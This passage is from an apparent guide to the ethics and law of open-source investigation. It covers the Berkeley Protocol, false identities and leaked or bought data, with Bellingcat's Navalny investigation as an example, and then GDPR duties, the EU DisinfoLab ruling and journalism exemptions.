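OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center present the Protocol as flexible guidance, and it binds nobody, which resolves part of this dispute. A newsroom that leaves out the custody log has adapted the Protocol to its own purpose. Bellingcat's use of the Protocol as a blueprint suggests that organisations that publish journalism can do this.

The Protocol's flexibility is a weaker answer to the complaint that it is hard to use. A reporter who opens it half an hour before a deadline has to work out alone which parts are safe to skip. Even CIR's specialists find long protocols hard to apply. These are good reasons to write a short text in newsroom language, whether or not it omits the two demands that Pérez de Acha wants to drop.

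### Minimisation and the people who are not suspects

The disagreement over minimisation is mainly about whom the rule protects. Pérez de Acha discusses it mostly as a safeguard for the accused, but a large collection of social media data usually covers many more bystanders than suspects.

Suppose a reporter investigating a militia downloads the posts and member list of a town's Facebook group, finds that 12 of its 3,000 members belong to the militia, and names only those 12. If the download was legal, the reporter has broken none of the six rules, which restrict what reporters publish and how they treat sources but barely cover what they store. If someone then steals the laptop, the thief has the family photographs, workplaces and quarrels of the other 2,988 members, who had nothing to do with the story. The Engine Room warns of this kind of risk when investigators move data from a public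 space into a private one, and gives hacking by a well-resourced government as an example of a likely threat.

The test of relevance would have prevented much of this if the reporter had applied it to each person before downloading. Applied that way, it comes close to the Protocol's requirement that each item serve a stated purpose, but it lacks a check on proportionality and a decision about when to delete the remaining data. Pérez de Acha's rule against exploiting sources supplies a reason for both. She observes that people post in grief or anger, in communities they thought were private, and that a reporter can learn a great deal about them without their knowledge. That imbalance begins when the reporter collects the data, whether or not the reporter publishes anything.

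Her argument about timing is stronger. In the first hour after a missile strike, a reporter can't tell which clips will matter, and some would disappear before the reporter could write an assessment of each one. The Protocol allows for some over-collection early in a case. A newsroom may also need its material later to defend the story against a complaint. A workable rule for reporters might be to save clips quickly, sort them within days, and then delete or lock away whatever is irrelevant to the story.

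Existing codes show that a minimisation rule can be short. Bellingcat tells researchers not to go beyond what is "reasonably required" to obtain evidence of suspected wrongdoing. Its *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) requires that information serve both an investigative purpose and the public interest before Bellingcat uses and publishes it, and that staff ask whether publication could harm anyone. ObSINT's *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* includes minimisation even though it was written for people who publish. Minimisation is also a legal duty under the GDPR, though the exemptions for journalism vary from country to country.

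### Chain of custody on a deadline

Pérez de Acha's objection to a formal chain of custody is stronger, because readers of a news story will never see the record, and a reporter checking a clip on deadline gains little from logging each copy a colleague makes. Even for human rights investigations, The Engine Room ties the standard of preservation to the investigation's goal, so a team preparing a lawsuit needs to meet a higher standard than one seeking publicity.

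But a reporter may not know which of these they are doing. A journalist may be the first person to save a video of an attack, and the platform may have removed it by the time a prosecutor wants it. Koenig points out that a private citizen's investigation may have "downstream effects" when it finds something that could be useful to a court.

An easy compromise is to keep an untouched copy of the file with its web address, download time and hash value. Software can do most of this in less than a minute. Some courts might give the file less weight without a full chain of custody, but the hash would still show whether it had changed. Such a copy is also useful to journalists because SPJ encourages them to provide access to source material where appropriate, and an editor who receives a complaint will want to see what the reporter saw.

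### Koenig's three steps

Codes that disagree, or that are silent, leave an investigator without an answer. Koenig (2024) proposes a procedure for such cases. The investigator first asks what the law allows, given their profession, their purpose and the countries involved. Anyone who decides to ignore the law should do so knowingly, aware of what it may do to the investigation and the people in it. Next, they consult their professional code, if they have one. If the code is silent, they weigh their options against three values that Koenig believes most open-source investigators share:

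- **Safety** covers the physical, digital and psychological welfare of everyone affected, including suspects, bystanders and the audience. It also covers the investigators. Koenig's practical advice includes turning down the sound on graphic footage, shrinking the window, and not watching it late at night or in bed.
- **Accuracy** requires verification and an active effort to disprove one's own theory. Peer review helps, and so does a team whose members know different languages and communities.
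- **Dignity** means treating people as more than a means to an end. Investigators should seek consent for sensitive material, credit those who did the work, and not turn an investigation into a game.

In a hypothetical case, a newsroom has a video, filmed from a window, of soldiers forcing six men into a truck. The army denies that it was in the town. A reporter has matched the view to one third-floor flat, and this match is the best proof of where the soldiers were. The newsroom must decide whether to publish the match.

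The law in the reporter's own country allows publication. In the country where the video was filmed, the person at the window may have committed an offence by filming troops. The reporter needs to know this, but it doesn't settle the question. The professional codes do address the question, so Koenig's procedure, read literally, would have the reporter follow them and stop there. But SPJ and Bellingcat both give reasons for each choice, because they favour openness about sources and methods and also tell journalists to weigh the harm that publication might do. The reporter therefore still needs the third step.

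As with any filming position, publishing the match serves accuracy, but withholding it is safer. To respect the dignity of the person who filmed, an investigator might ask them whether to publish it. But The Engine Room warns that contacting someone whose messages the authorities are reading can put them in danger.

The newsroom can often compromise. It could name the street but not the building, let an outside expert check the match, and tell readers what it has left out and why. CIR does something similar when linking to a source would cause harm, describing how its staff found the material and why they believe it is genuine. The newsroom could also wait to publish until the person has moved away.

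Now suppose that any frame of the video shows the angle clearly enough for a soldier to work out which window it was filmed from. The newsroom then has to either publish no images, which leaves readers with only its word against the army's, or expose the person who filmed. Safety is a reason to publish as well as to withhold, because publicity might protect the six men. Koenig tells investigators to prioritise the safety of everyone with a stake in the case, but doesn't explain how to choose when protecting one person endangers another. Dignity doesn't settle the question either. The person who filmed may have posted the video despite knowing the risk because they wanted the world to see it, and withholding it would then override their choice.

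The three steps include no weights for settling this and no rule for who should decide. A team could use The Engine Room's ranking exercise to agree on an order of values before the video arrives, which would at least make its decisions consistent. Two newsrooms could still follow Koenig's procedure and reach different decisions, with one publishing the stills because it ranked truth-seeking first and the other withholding them because it ranked compassion first.

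## May an investigator use a false identity, leaked files or bought data?

The Berkeley Protocol allows an investigator to use a false identity to view material that is open to everyone, but not to enter a restricted group or draw information out of a person. Leaked files that someone else has already posted count as open, though law and ethics limit their use. Records bought from corrupt employees are the hardest case. Bellingcat used such records in 2020 to identify Russian agents who had trailed the opposition politician Alexey Navalny before his poisoning, but its reasons would not justify most other purchases.

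### False identities

Many social media sites show their content only to people with an account. An investigator who logs in under their own name may leave a trail that leads a suspect to them or to the people helping them. OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center therefore recommend virtual identities as a security measure. Anyone who traces the account should find a consistent, convincing person with no link to the investigation. Investigators should never use real people's photographs, phone numbers or email addresses to build the identity. They should also record how they created the account and what they did with it, in case they have to explain it in court.

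Suppose a researcher studying a militia logs in under the invented name "Anna" and reads its public page. The Protocol allows this. The false name hides who is reading, but the researcher could see the same page under their real name. The researcher goes too far if Anna gets into the militia's closed group by telling an administrator that she supports the cause, or if she messages a member to ask where his unit is going. In both cases, the researcher gets the information only because of the lie.

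The Protocol warns that such deception can violate the target's privacy, damage the investigation's reputation and contaminate the information. For example, a militia member who thinks he is talking to an admirer may exaggerate.

Even Anna's permitted visit probably breaks the site's rules. The Protocol cites Facebook's terms of service, which require people to use their everyday name and keep only one account. Scraping (collecting data from a site with automated tools) often breaches a platform's terms too. The usual penalty is losing access to the site, but either breach may also be illegal in some countries.

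In *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*, Pérez de Acha calls "We don't misrepresent ourselves" a fraught principle for reporters in the United States, and says European news organisations are considerably more permissive about undercover work. Her example is a reporter posing as a white supremacist to get into a Facebook group. An American newsroom with a strict rule would forbid this, and might object even to Anna's silent visit to a public page. A European editor might approve the infiltration if the story mattered enough. The contrast isn't absolute, since SPJ's 2014 code accepts undercover methods when open ones will not yield information vital to the public. The Protocol is therefore stricter about infiltration than many European newsrooms, but more relaxed about false names than some American ones.

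### Leaked and hacked files

Hacked company emails posted on a public website are technically open under the Protocol's definition, which depends on how the investigator gets the information. But the hacker still wronged the company and the people who wrote the emails, even though anyone can now read them.

Some leaked emails may be legally privileged, and a court may refuse to admit them. A violation of privacy is one of the few grounds on which judges at the International Criminal Court may exclude evidence. Copyright usually stays with whoever created the material, so publishing a document in full may require that person's consent. An investigator may also be unable to establish who wrote a document or whether the leaker altered it.

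Now suppose that one of the emails contains a password to the company's document store. The leak has made the password public, but the store is still closed to the public. The Protocol gives the use of a leaked password as an example of unauthorised access. An investigator who reads the emails takes advantage of a break-in that someone else committed, but one who uses the password commits a new break-in.

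A server that the company left unsecured by mistake is harder to classify. The Protocol counts data "exposed by security vulnerabilities" as technically open. Pérez de Acha's rule against hacking applies even to unsecured systems, and she defines open-source information as information that is public by design or available through legal means. The hacked emails might not meet that definition. Her rule is safer for an investigator to follow, because a prosecutor may not care that the server counts as open under the Protocol. Taken literally, however, her rule would prohibit much of Bellingcat's work on Russia.

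### How Bellingcat used bought records

On 20 August 2020, Navalny fell into a coma on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. Laboratories in Germany and elsewhere found that someone had poisoned him with a Novichok nerve agent. Bellingcat's *FSB Team of Chemical Weapon Experts Implicated in Alexey Navalny Novichok Poisoning* (2020), a joint investigation with the Russian outlet The Insider, *Der Spiegel* and CNN, named members of a secret unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. It reported that they had made 37 trips to the same destinations as Navalny since 2017. Russia denied any involvement.

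Bellingcat's companion article *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) explains the method. The team guessed that anyone following Navalny would avoid his flights. They searched passenger lists for people who flew to Novosibirsk, his first stop, on the day he arrived or the day before, and had tickets from Tomsk to Moscow for the day he left or the day after. The search found "Aleksey Frolov", who had bought the return ticket but never boarded.

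Two other men were on the same booking. One, Vladimir Panyaev, was travelling under his real name, and an app that pools people's phone contacts listed him as "FSB Vladimir Alexandrovich Panyaev". Frolov had no taxpayer number, car or registered address. Panyaev had once flown with an Aleksey Alexandrov. Alexandrov was born exactly a year after Frolov's supposed date of birth, and his wife's maiden name was Frolova. His phone records placed him near Navalny's hotels in both cities. Bellingcat concluded that Frolov was Alexandrov's cover identity.

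According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN 2021), the team bought phone logs, passenger lists, travel histories and passport files. They combined these with free search tools, social media and previously leaked databases. The sellers are often low-level employees of banks, phone companies and police departments, though automated accounts on Telegram sell some of the data. Bellingcat put the price of a basic file on a named person at about €10, and several months of phone records at a few hundred euros.

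Whether this was open-source work depends on the type of record. The Protocol accepts paid services that are open to every member of the public, and a Telegram bot that sells to anyone seems to qualify. But the Protocol also excludes unauthorised access, and a phone company clerk has no authority to sell a customer's call log. It doesn't cover cases where the seller, rather than the investigator, breaks the rules.

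A sensible test is whether the buyer's request causes the breach. A bot that searches an old leak uses a past breach, but a clerk who pulls a fresh call log commits a new one because a customer asked for it. On this test, the fresh records were closed-source. Christo Grozev, Bellingcat's lead researcher on the case, drew a similar distinction when he told GIJN that he counts the old travel databases as open source because the team downloaded them from earlier leaks and didn't have to buy them.

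The investigation also involved a false identity. Navalny phoned one of the operatives, pretending to be an FSB supervisor, and kept him talking for about 40 minutes. The man said the unit had put the poison on Navalny's underwear. Navalny was the victim, not a reporter, but Bellingcat published the recording. By the Protocol's standard, the call used a pretext to extract information, so it was not open-source work. It produced a detail the team had not found in any database, but that detail rests on one man's account.

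### The defence and the objections

Bellingcat's defence relies heavily on the lack of any other route. When it published, no law enforcement agency in any country was investigating, and no country except Russia, the suspect, had offered its jurisdiction. Grozev says he pays for data only when he suspects serious wrongdoing by a state and has exhausted other means. He also wants a strong hypothesis from open sources or traditional reporting first. On joint projects, he told GIJN, the outlet with the highest ethical standards can veto a decision. Edward Wasserman, a media ethicist at Berkeley, thought the crime far outweighed the privacy claim, but warned against using the same methods for salacious trivia.

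Records obtained in the public interest can still be false. A security service that learned of the investigation could have planted false data, so Bellingcat compared names, birth dates and passport numbers with databases that had leaked years earlier, before anyone had a reason to alter them for this case. It found no contradictions. Andrey Zakharov of the BBC's Russian Service had also tested the market by buying his own passport file and phone records, and a relative's phone records, and found the data accurate.

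Genuine records can still mislead. The Nation Thailand's *Bellingcat breaks stories that newsrooms envy* (2021), a reprinted *Washington Post* article, describes an error by The Insider. Citing a leaked database, the outlet reported that the daughter of a senior Russian official held both French and Russian citizenship. She had not answered its questions, and the French government, citing privacy, had declined to confirm the claim. After publication, she showed another outlet a French residence permit, which suggested that she might only have a home there. The Insider had to amend the story. Checking her name and birth date against other leaks would not have prevented the error, because the doubt was about her citizenship, not her identity.

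Paying for records may also encourage people to steal more of them. Dorothy Byrne, a trustee of the Ethical Journalism Network, asks reporters to consider whether they are encouraging crime and what the criminal will do with the money. She thinks a large payment is more likely to fund further crimes. Grozev replies that his purchases were cheap, but a clerk who receives even a small payment learns that the records will sell, and the next buyer may be a blackmailer. The clerk is also at risk, because sellers often face criminal charges, as Bellingcat notes. One broker had thought Grozev was an ordinary small-time criminal and sent him an angry letter after publication.

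For legal reasons, Bellingcat does not spend its foundation money on leaked data, and researchers such as Grozev pay for it themselves. This may protect the organisation and its donors, but the individual bears the cost and possibly some of the legal risk. Byrne's checklist includes a related question about whether anyone on the team, especially a young journalist, felt pressure to break the normal rules.

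Bellingcat itself calls the market's implications for privacy "obvious and terrifying". Grozev considers spies' false identities fair game "because they're fake people". That reasoning may cover Frolov, but not Alexandrov's wife, whose maiden name helped to expose him, or the ordinary passengers named on the lists the team searched. Aric Toler, who wrote *Hunting the Hunters*, told the *Post* that Bellingcat decides case by case how much to publish, to avoid exposing suspects' relatives. By 2023, Bellingcat had a staff ethics committee that debated dilemmas and logged its decisions as precedents.

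Bellingcat told readers where its records came from, but CNN's report cited phone records and flight manifests "obtained by Bellingcat" without explaining how. Alicia Shepard, a former ombudsman for NPR, criticised the omission, and CNN replied that Bellingcat had explained its methods in full. Shepard has the better argument, because viewers who don't know that a record came from an illegal market can't judge how far to trust it. But openness may have made such records harder to get. Grozev said in Deutsche Welle's *Bellingcat on Navalny* that he wasn't sure such purchases would remain possible, and Russian legislators soon took up a bill to protect security officers' data.

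The purchases were defensible because someone had attempted murder with a chemical weapon, the suspect was a state, no police force was investigating, and the team could check the data. Without those conditions, the harm to bystanders and the encouragement to thieves would be much harder to excuse.

### Chips and data centres

Investigators who track AI chips and data centres face the same choices, though usually with less at stake than in an attempted murder case. For example, an electrician might post photographs from inside a new data centre. If any registered user can see them, viewing them is open-source work, even from a virtual identity. If only approved contacts can see them, it isn't open-source work to send the electrician a contact request while posing as a colleague. Openly asking the electrician how many server racks the building holds isn't open-source work either, though it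 may be good journalism. Scraping the public posts of everyone who works for the contractor could still be open-source work, but it may breach the site's terms and would raise data-protection questions about people who have nothing to do with the inquiry.

A chip supplier's customer list is technically open if a hacker has already posted it on a public site. If an employee sends it privately to an investigator, it is closed-source, though the investigator may still use it lawfully. Logging in with a customer's password found in the leak to count the orders is unauthorised access. A posted list needs outside confirmation, because a rival could have edited it and an order doesn't prove that the chips arrived. Most of the companies on it will have done nothing wrong, so the public-interest case for naming them is weaker than the case for naming Navalny's pursuers.

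Customs records are open-source when a commercial database lawfully obtains them and sells them to any subscriber, but not when a customs officer copies them for a bribe. An investigator should therefore ask the vendor where the records came from before relying on them. To justify paying the officer, an investigator would need reasons close to Bellingcat's, and wanting a more precise estimate of a company's chip stock would not be enough.

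A reporter who poses as a chip buyer is getting information by lying to someone, which is not open-source work. Some newsrooms might still approve it as undercover reporting, for example to expose a smuggler who would never talk to a journalist. The reporter would need to word the findings carefully, since a dealer who offers 500 restricted chips may not have any. The reporter could start by reading and saving the dealer's public advertisement, which requires no deception.

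## When does data-protection law apply to public information?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has no general exception for public information, so it covers information about an identifiable living person even when anyone can read it online. It permits a good deal of open-source work, provided the investigator has a lawful reason and takes certain precautions. Belgium's Autorité de protection des données fined an NGO and a researcher over a study of French Twitter users in *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), a detailed ruling on such work.

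Investigators can work out their legal position by asking whether they hold personal data, who is responsible for it, whether the GDPR covers them, and what legal basis they have for processing it. Suppose a researcher at an NGO in Lyon suspects a shipping company of breaking an arms embargo. The researcher builds a spreadsheet of the ships' movements and adds the names and job histories of crew members from public LinkedIn profiles.

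### Personal data and controllers

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A ship's tonnage and route are not normally personal data, and neither is most information about companies. Crew members' names are personal data, and so is a row that gives only a rank, a ship and a date, if a reader could work out who held that post. A person is identifiable if the researcher or anyone else could identify them using means they are reasonably likely to use. Three columns that each fit hundreds of sailors may together fit only one, which is known as the mosaic effect.

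Replacing the names with codes, known as pseudonymisation, reduces the risk, but the spreadsheet remains personal data for anyone who can match the codes to the names. It is less clear whether the coded version is personal data for someone who receives it without the key. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 that pseudonymised data can be personal data in certain circumstances.

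The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for that processing. A staff researcher's employer is usually the controller. A freelancer may be the controller, and two parties who make these decisions together are joint controllers. A company that handles data only on a controller's instructions, such as a firm that collects posts for a client, is a processor, and the controller needs a contract with it.

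### Investigators outside the EU, and hobbyists

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, wherever the people in their data live. The Lyon NGO therefore has the same duties towards a sailor in Manila as towards one in Marseille. An organisation with no EU establishment comes under the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. An NGO in Toronto would probably be monitoring if it followed the posts of a crew in Marseille for six months, but probably not if it looked up a captain's job title once.

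The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. Someone who looks up passing ships out of curiosity and keeps the notes at home can probably rely on this exception, but would usually lose it by publishing them. In the *Lindqvist* case (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put details of her fellow parish workers on a web page. The Court of Justice held that this was not a household activity, because an indefinite number of people could read the page. European users of a public forum who tried to name a bomber, as Reddit users did after the Boston Marathon attack, would have difficulty relying on the exception for the same reason.

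### Finding a legal basis

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is rarely practical, because asking a suspect for it reveals the investigation. Another basis covers tasks in the public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for the task. The Autorité de protection des données refused it to an NGO that fought disinformation, although it accepted that the NGO's aims served the public. Most independent investigators therefore rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to pass three tests:

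- **Purpose:** the interest has to be legitimate. Exposing a breach of an arms embargo would qualify, and so would defending one's work against critics.
- **Necessity:** the investigator must have no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose. The Lyon researcher may need the names of the captains and cargo officers, but probably not those of the cooks.
- **Balance:** the interest has to outweigh the interests and rights of the people in the data. This depends on what those people could reasonably expect, how the processing might harm them, and what the investigator has done to protect them.

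Public availability is a factor in the third test, but it doesn't decide the outcome. A sailor who publishes a job history expects recruiters to read it, and might be surprised to find it in a file on arms smuggling. The researcher has a better case for including a captain who chose to switch off the ship's tracking signal than a trainee who happened to be on board.

The Belgian regulator also treats such work as reusing data that people gave to a platform for another purpose. The investigator must therefore consider how much the new purpose differs from the original one, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse might affect the people concerned. Those people can object to the processing, and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

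### Telling people about the data

Article 14 covers data that a controller obtained from somewhere other than the person concerned, as happens in nearly all open-source work. The controller must tell people who it is, what data it holds and why, where the data came from, and what rights they have. It must do so within a month, or sooner if it passes the data on. France's regulator, the CNIL, has said since 2016 that mass collection of data from social networks is illegal if nobody has informed the users.

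This duty would defeat many investigations, because notifying suspects alerts them, just as asking for their consent does. But the controller doesn't have to notify people individually if doing so is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the aims of the processing. It must then protect them in other ways, including by publishing the information that the notices would have contained. The NGO could post a privacy notice on its website explaining that it collects public profiles in the shipping industry, without revealing which company it is investigating. National exemptions for journalism may remove the duty altogether.

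### Sensitive data and suspected offences

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban also covers genetic data and biometric data used to identify people. To process any of this data, an investigator needs one of the listed exceptions as well as a legal basis under Article 6.

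The exception most useful to open-source investigators covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". A sailor who names his trade union on his profile has made his membership public. The exception doesn't apply if an investigator guesses the sailor's religion from the people he follows, because the sailor never published that conclusion.

Article 10, on criminal convictions and offences, can be a greater obstacle. It allows private bodies to process such data only if EU or national law authorises it, and has no exception for what people have made public. Labelling someone a "suspected smuggler" in a spreadsheet could therefore cause more legal trouble than recording their name. The UK kept a version of the GDPR after Brexit, and its law expressly includes alleged offences in this category. Investigators who keep lists of suspects need to check the national rules, including any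 exemption for journalism.

### Assessments, records and security

The controller must carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, such as large-scale use of sensitive data. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, considers whether it is proportionate, and identifies the risks and ways to reduce them. The controller must also keep the data secure and report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours.

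Organisations with fewer than 250 people don't usually need to keep a register of their data processing, but they do if they handle sensitive data. An NGO with three members can therefore need much the same paperwork as a large company. Most of it overlaps with the Berkeley Protocol's recommendations, such as a stated purpose, a threat assessment and a policy on deletion. An investigator who follows the Protocol would also have to record the legal basis for the processing and its effect on the people in the data.

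### The EU DisinfoLab study

On 18 July 2018, *Le Monde* broke the story of a scandal involving Alexandre Benalla, an aide to President Emmanuel Macron. It drew unusually heavy traffic on Twitter, much of it from a small number of accounts. EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian NGO with three volunteer founders, wanted to know whether these accounts belonged to ordinary activists or disinformation had inflated the traffic. One founder, Nicolas Vanderbiest, was also a researcher at the Université catholique de Louvain. He had already published an article on the subject on his blog, and the NGO commissioned him to expand it.

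The Autorité de protection des données found that the study used data from 55,000 Twitter users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four groups. Three were political communities, and the fourth combined the media with supporters of Macron's party. The study also used earlier work on users' supposed closeness to the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik.

Critics attacked the study before it came out and demanded to see the sources. On 5 August, Vanderbiest tweeted a link to two files of raw data. The NGO put two more online on 7 August and published the study the next day. Anyone with the links could download the files. They contained Twitter handles, some of which were people's full names, and biographies that in some cases mentioned the user's religion or sexual orientation. One file listed accounts by name and labelled them pro-Russian. More than 240 people complained, nearly all to the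 CNIL, but the Belgian regulator took the lead because the NGO and Vanderbiest were both in Belgium.

The NGO blamed Vanderbiest for the study, saying that he had chosen the methods, while he blamed the NGO, saying that he had worked under its direction. The regulator held them jointly responsible, because the NGO had commissioned, edited and published the study, while Vanderbiest had volunteered to write it and had picked the software that collected the tweets. His responsibility was limited because the NGO had editorial control. Each was the sole controller of the raw files they had posted. Vanderbiest was still responsible even though he was unpaid, and the NGO could not pass its own duties to a volunteer.

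### Why the study fared better than the files

The NGO had not told the 55,000 users about the study, and it claimed the exemptions for both research and journalism. The regulator rejected the research defence, reasoning that a researcher who profiles people politically owes them safeguards, at least a register, an impact assessment and a public privacy policy. The NGO had none of these. Five press interviews by one of its directors in early August were no substitute, because they lacked the required information.

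The journalism defence succeeded on this point because notifying the users could have compromised the study, and the regulator accepted that non-journalists could rely on the exemption under the law that applied in 2018. The regulator thought that scientists had to be more open than journalists, who could cite a data-collection tool without explaining how it handled personal data. So although the NGO had wanted the credibility of science, it was better off presenting its study as journalism.

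Doing journalism did not excuse the NGO from carrying out an impact assessment, keeping a register, signing contracts with the companies that supplied its data tools, or securing its data properly. It had not pseudonymised the files or kept them in a secure system under its control, which allowed Vanderbiest to post two of them without permission. It also failed to report that breach, and blamed this on the media storm and threats against its members.

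The ruling is only a limited endorsement of such studies. The regulator said that journalism and research can both rest on legitimate interests, but it did not apply the three tests to the study itself. It also did not identify an Article 9 exception that would allow someone to sort thousands of people by political leaning. Another investigator who ran a similar study could still be challenged on both points.

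The regulator did apply the three tests to the raw files, and it accepted the NGO's purpose, which was to open its sources to debate and defend its reputation. But publication failed the necessity test, because the NGO could have replaced the handles with codes, removed the biographies and given access only to people who asked and qualified. According to the study, only interested researchers and accredited journalists were supposed to get the data.

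Publication also failed the balance test. The NGO pointed out that Twitter's terms described posts as public and allowed their use in research. The regulator replied that users could not have expected a stranger to label them pro-Russian and publish the list. Users who mentioned their sexual orientation in their bios had even less reason to expect that information to circulate in a political dispute. The files exposed these people to discrimination and could damage their professional reputations.

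The NGO argued that the handles were already pseudonyms. The argument failed because the NGO had not checked whether readers could identify the people behind them. A user's handle may also appear on other sites beside a photograph or an employer's name.

Neither exemption covered the files. The research exemption would have required the NGO to limit access and bind the recipients to confidentiality. For the journalism exemption, the regulator required a publisher to be able to weigh the public interest against the position of each person named. The NGO could not have done this for so many people in the short time before it posted the files. A shorter list of influential accounts, each checked separately, would have been more likely to qualify.

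The regulator also doubted whether anyone needed the raw data, and suggested that a clearer description of the collection software might have answered some of the criticism. This is less convincing, because a critic who thinks the study put an account in the wrong group needs to see the account, not a description of the software. Controlled access to the data would meet that need and is more practical than releasing everything or nothing.

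### The penalties

The Belgian regulator first proposed only a warning and a reprimand. The CNIL objected that fines were needed because of the number of complaints, the sensitivity of the data and the seriousness of the breaches. In its final decision, the Belgian regulator reprimanded both parties and fined the NGO €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million, or more for large companies, for breaches of its basic principles.

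The regulator took into account that the defendants were a small non-profit and an individual, that Belgium had not yet written its exemptions into law, and that both had apologised and acted quickly to limit the damage. It closed the complaints about missing contracts and records without a penalty, because the GDPR had applied for only about two months. The regulator held it against the NGO that it had sent inspectors undated compliance documents and only later admitted that the documents did not exist at the time of the study.

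In September 2018, the NGO destroyed its data under a bailiff's supervision. But other people had already downloaded the files, and the regulator said copies were still circulating online when it published its decision more than three years later.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on personal data. Federal laws cover particular records, such as credit reports and drivers' licence files, and a growing number of states have their own privacy acts. The state acts usually make wide exceptions for public information. California's act, one of the strictest, excludes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. It applies mainly to larger businesses, so it does not cover most NGOs.

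An American NGO studying American users could therefore probably have collected the same tweets without notifying anyone or writing an impact assessment. Constitutional protection for free speech would make it hard to punish the NGO for publishing accurate information obtained lawfully, but labelling someone pro-Russian could still lead to a defamation claim. Some states also strictly regulate particular techniques. In Illinois, for instance, private organisations generally need written consent to collect scans of people's faces. An American group that monitors people in the EU may also come under the GDPR.

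### Has the Digital Omnibus changed the definitions?

As of early December 2026, the GDPR's definitions have not changed. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Researchers who could not identify the people behind a list of Twitter handles might then have argued that the GDPR did not cover it, even though some of their readers could have recognised the names.

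The EU's data-protection authorities and member states objected. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed a position on 21 October 2026 that keeps the existing definition. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two institutions then have to negotiate, so the definition could still change.

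The Council wants new rules on pseudonymisation instead. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a new Article 29a that would move the test of which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used into the main text of the law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, would also give an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents other people from identifying someone. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to third parties who have the means to identify people. Investigators risk doing this when they release coded data to the public.

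The April text also defined scientific research, based on independence, contribution to the public interest, systematic method, ethical standards and verifiable results. If a definition like this became law, investigators could more easily tell whether their work counts as research, but they would still need the kind of safeguards that EU DisinfoLab lacked.

A provision on AI has caused more controversy. The Austrian privacy group noyb claims in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would make nearly any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Rudl describes it more narrowly, as letting companies train AI on personal data under the existing legitimate-interests basis, with a right to object. Investigators who use a language model to sort people's posts can't rely on either reading yet and still have to pass the three tests.

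## Who can claim the exemptions for journalism and research?

Under EU law, people who publish checked and edited information for the public can usually claim an exemption for journalism, even if they don't work for a media company. Researchers have a separate, narrower set of exemptions. The GDPR leaves the details to each country, so an investigation may be exempt from a duty in one country but not in another. In July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) defined journalism more precisely, and its definition excludes businesses that simply sell raw records about people.

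### Article 85 and national law

Article 85(1) of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and information. Article 85(2) requires them to create exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression, where these are necessary to reconcile the two rights. The exemptions can cover most of the regulation, including its principles, the need for a legal basis, the rights of the people the data is about and the regulator's powers. They cannot cover Chapter VIII, which gives people the right to complain, sue and claim compensation.

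When national rules differ, the law of the country that governs the controller should apply. A newsroom in Berlin therefore generally works under German rules, even when it writes about a Romanian politician. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Third-Party Intervention* compares several countries. Seven civil liberties groups submitted this brief to the European Court of Human Rights in 2026. Romania's data-protection regulator, ANSPDCP, has published the text of the Romanian rule.

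| Country | Rule for journalism |
|---|---|
| Germany | Most of the GDPR does not apply, but journalists must keep the data secure and may not use it for other purposes |
| Poland | A list of articles does not apply, including those on legal bases, notice and access |
| Austria | The Constitutional Court struck down a blanket exemption and required a weighing of privacy against the media's interests |
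| Romania | The exemption covers only data that the person has clearly made public, or that relates closely to their public status or to the public character of the facts |
| Hungary | No specific rule, so courts weigh the two rights in each case |

A reporter in Germany could probably investigate a mayor's undeclared villa without notifying the mayor. In Romania, the reporter would have to show that each detail was closely linked to the mayor's official role or to a matter of public concern. In Hungary, the reporter might not learn which duties applied until a court ruled on the story.

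### Satamedia and Buivids

The CJEU has long defined journalism by its purpose, not by who does it. In *Satamedia* (2008), a Finnish company had printed the names and incomes of about 1.2 million people from public tax records, and a related company sent the same details to customers by text message. The Court held that an activity is journalistic if its sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium and even if the publisher makes a profit. Finnish judges then applied this test and decided that publishing the data wholesale was not journalism. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the resulting ban.

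*Buivids* (2019) concerned a Latvian man who filmed officers in a police station while he was making a statement, and posted the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to expose police misconduct. The CJEU held that he could claim the exemption even though he was not a professional journalist, but that not everything people post online is journalism. It left the Latvian court to decide whether he had posted the video to inform the public. The ruling matters to open-source investigators because many of them work for NGOs or on their own.

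### Legal Newsdesk Sweden

The Swedish company Legal Newsdesk Sweden runs Lexbase, a database in which anyone who pays can look up people and businesses that have faced criminal proceedings. A man known in the case as ND, who was convicted in January 2011, asked the company to erase his data. It did not do so immediately, but removed the judgment in February 2024 under its own storage policy. ND sued for 300,000 kronor, about €26,000.

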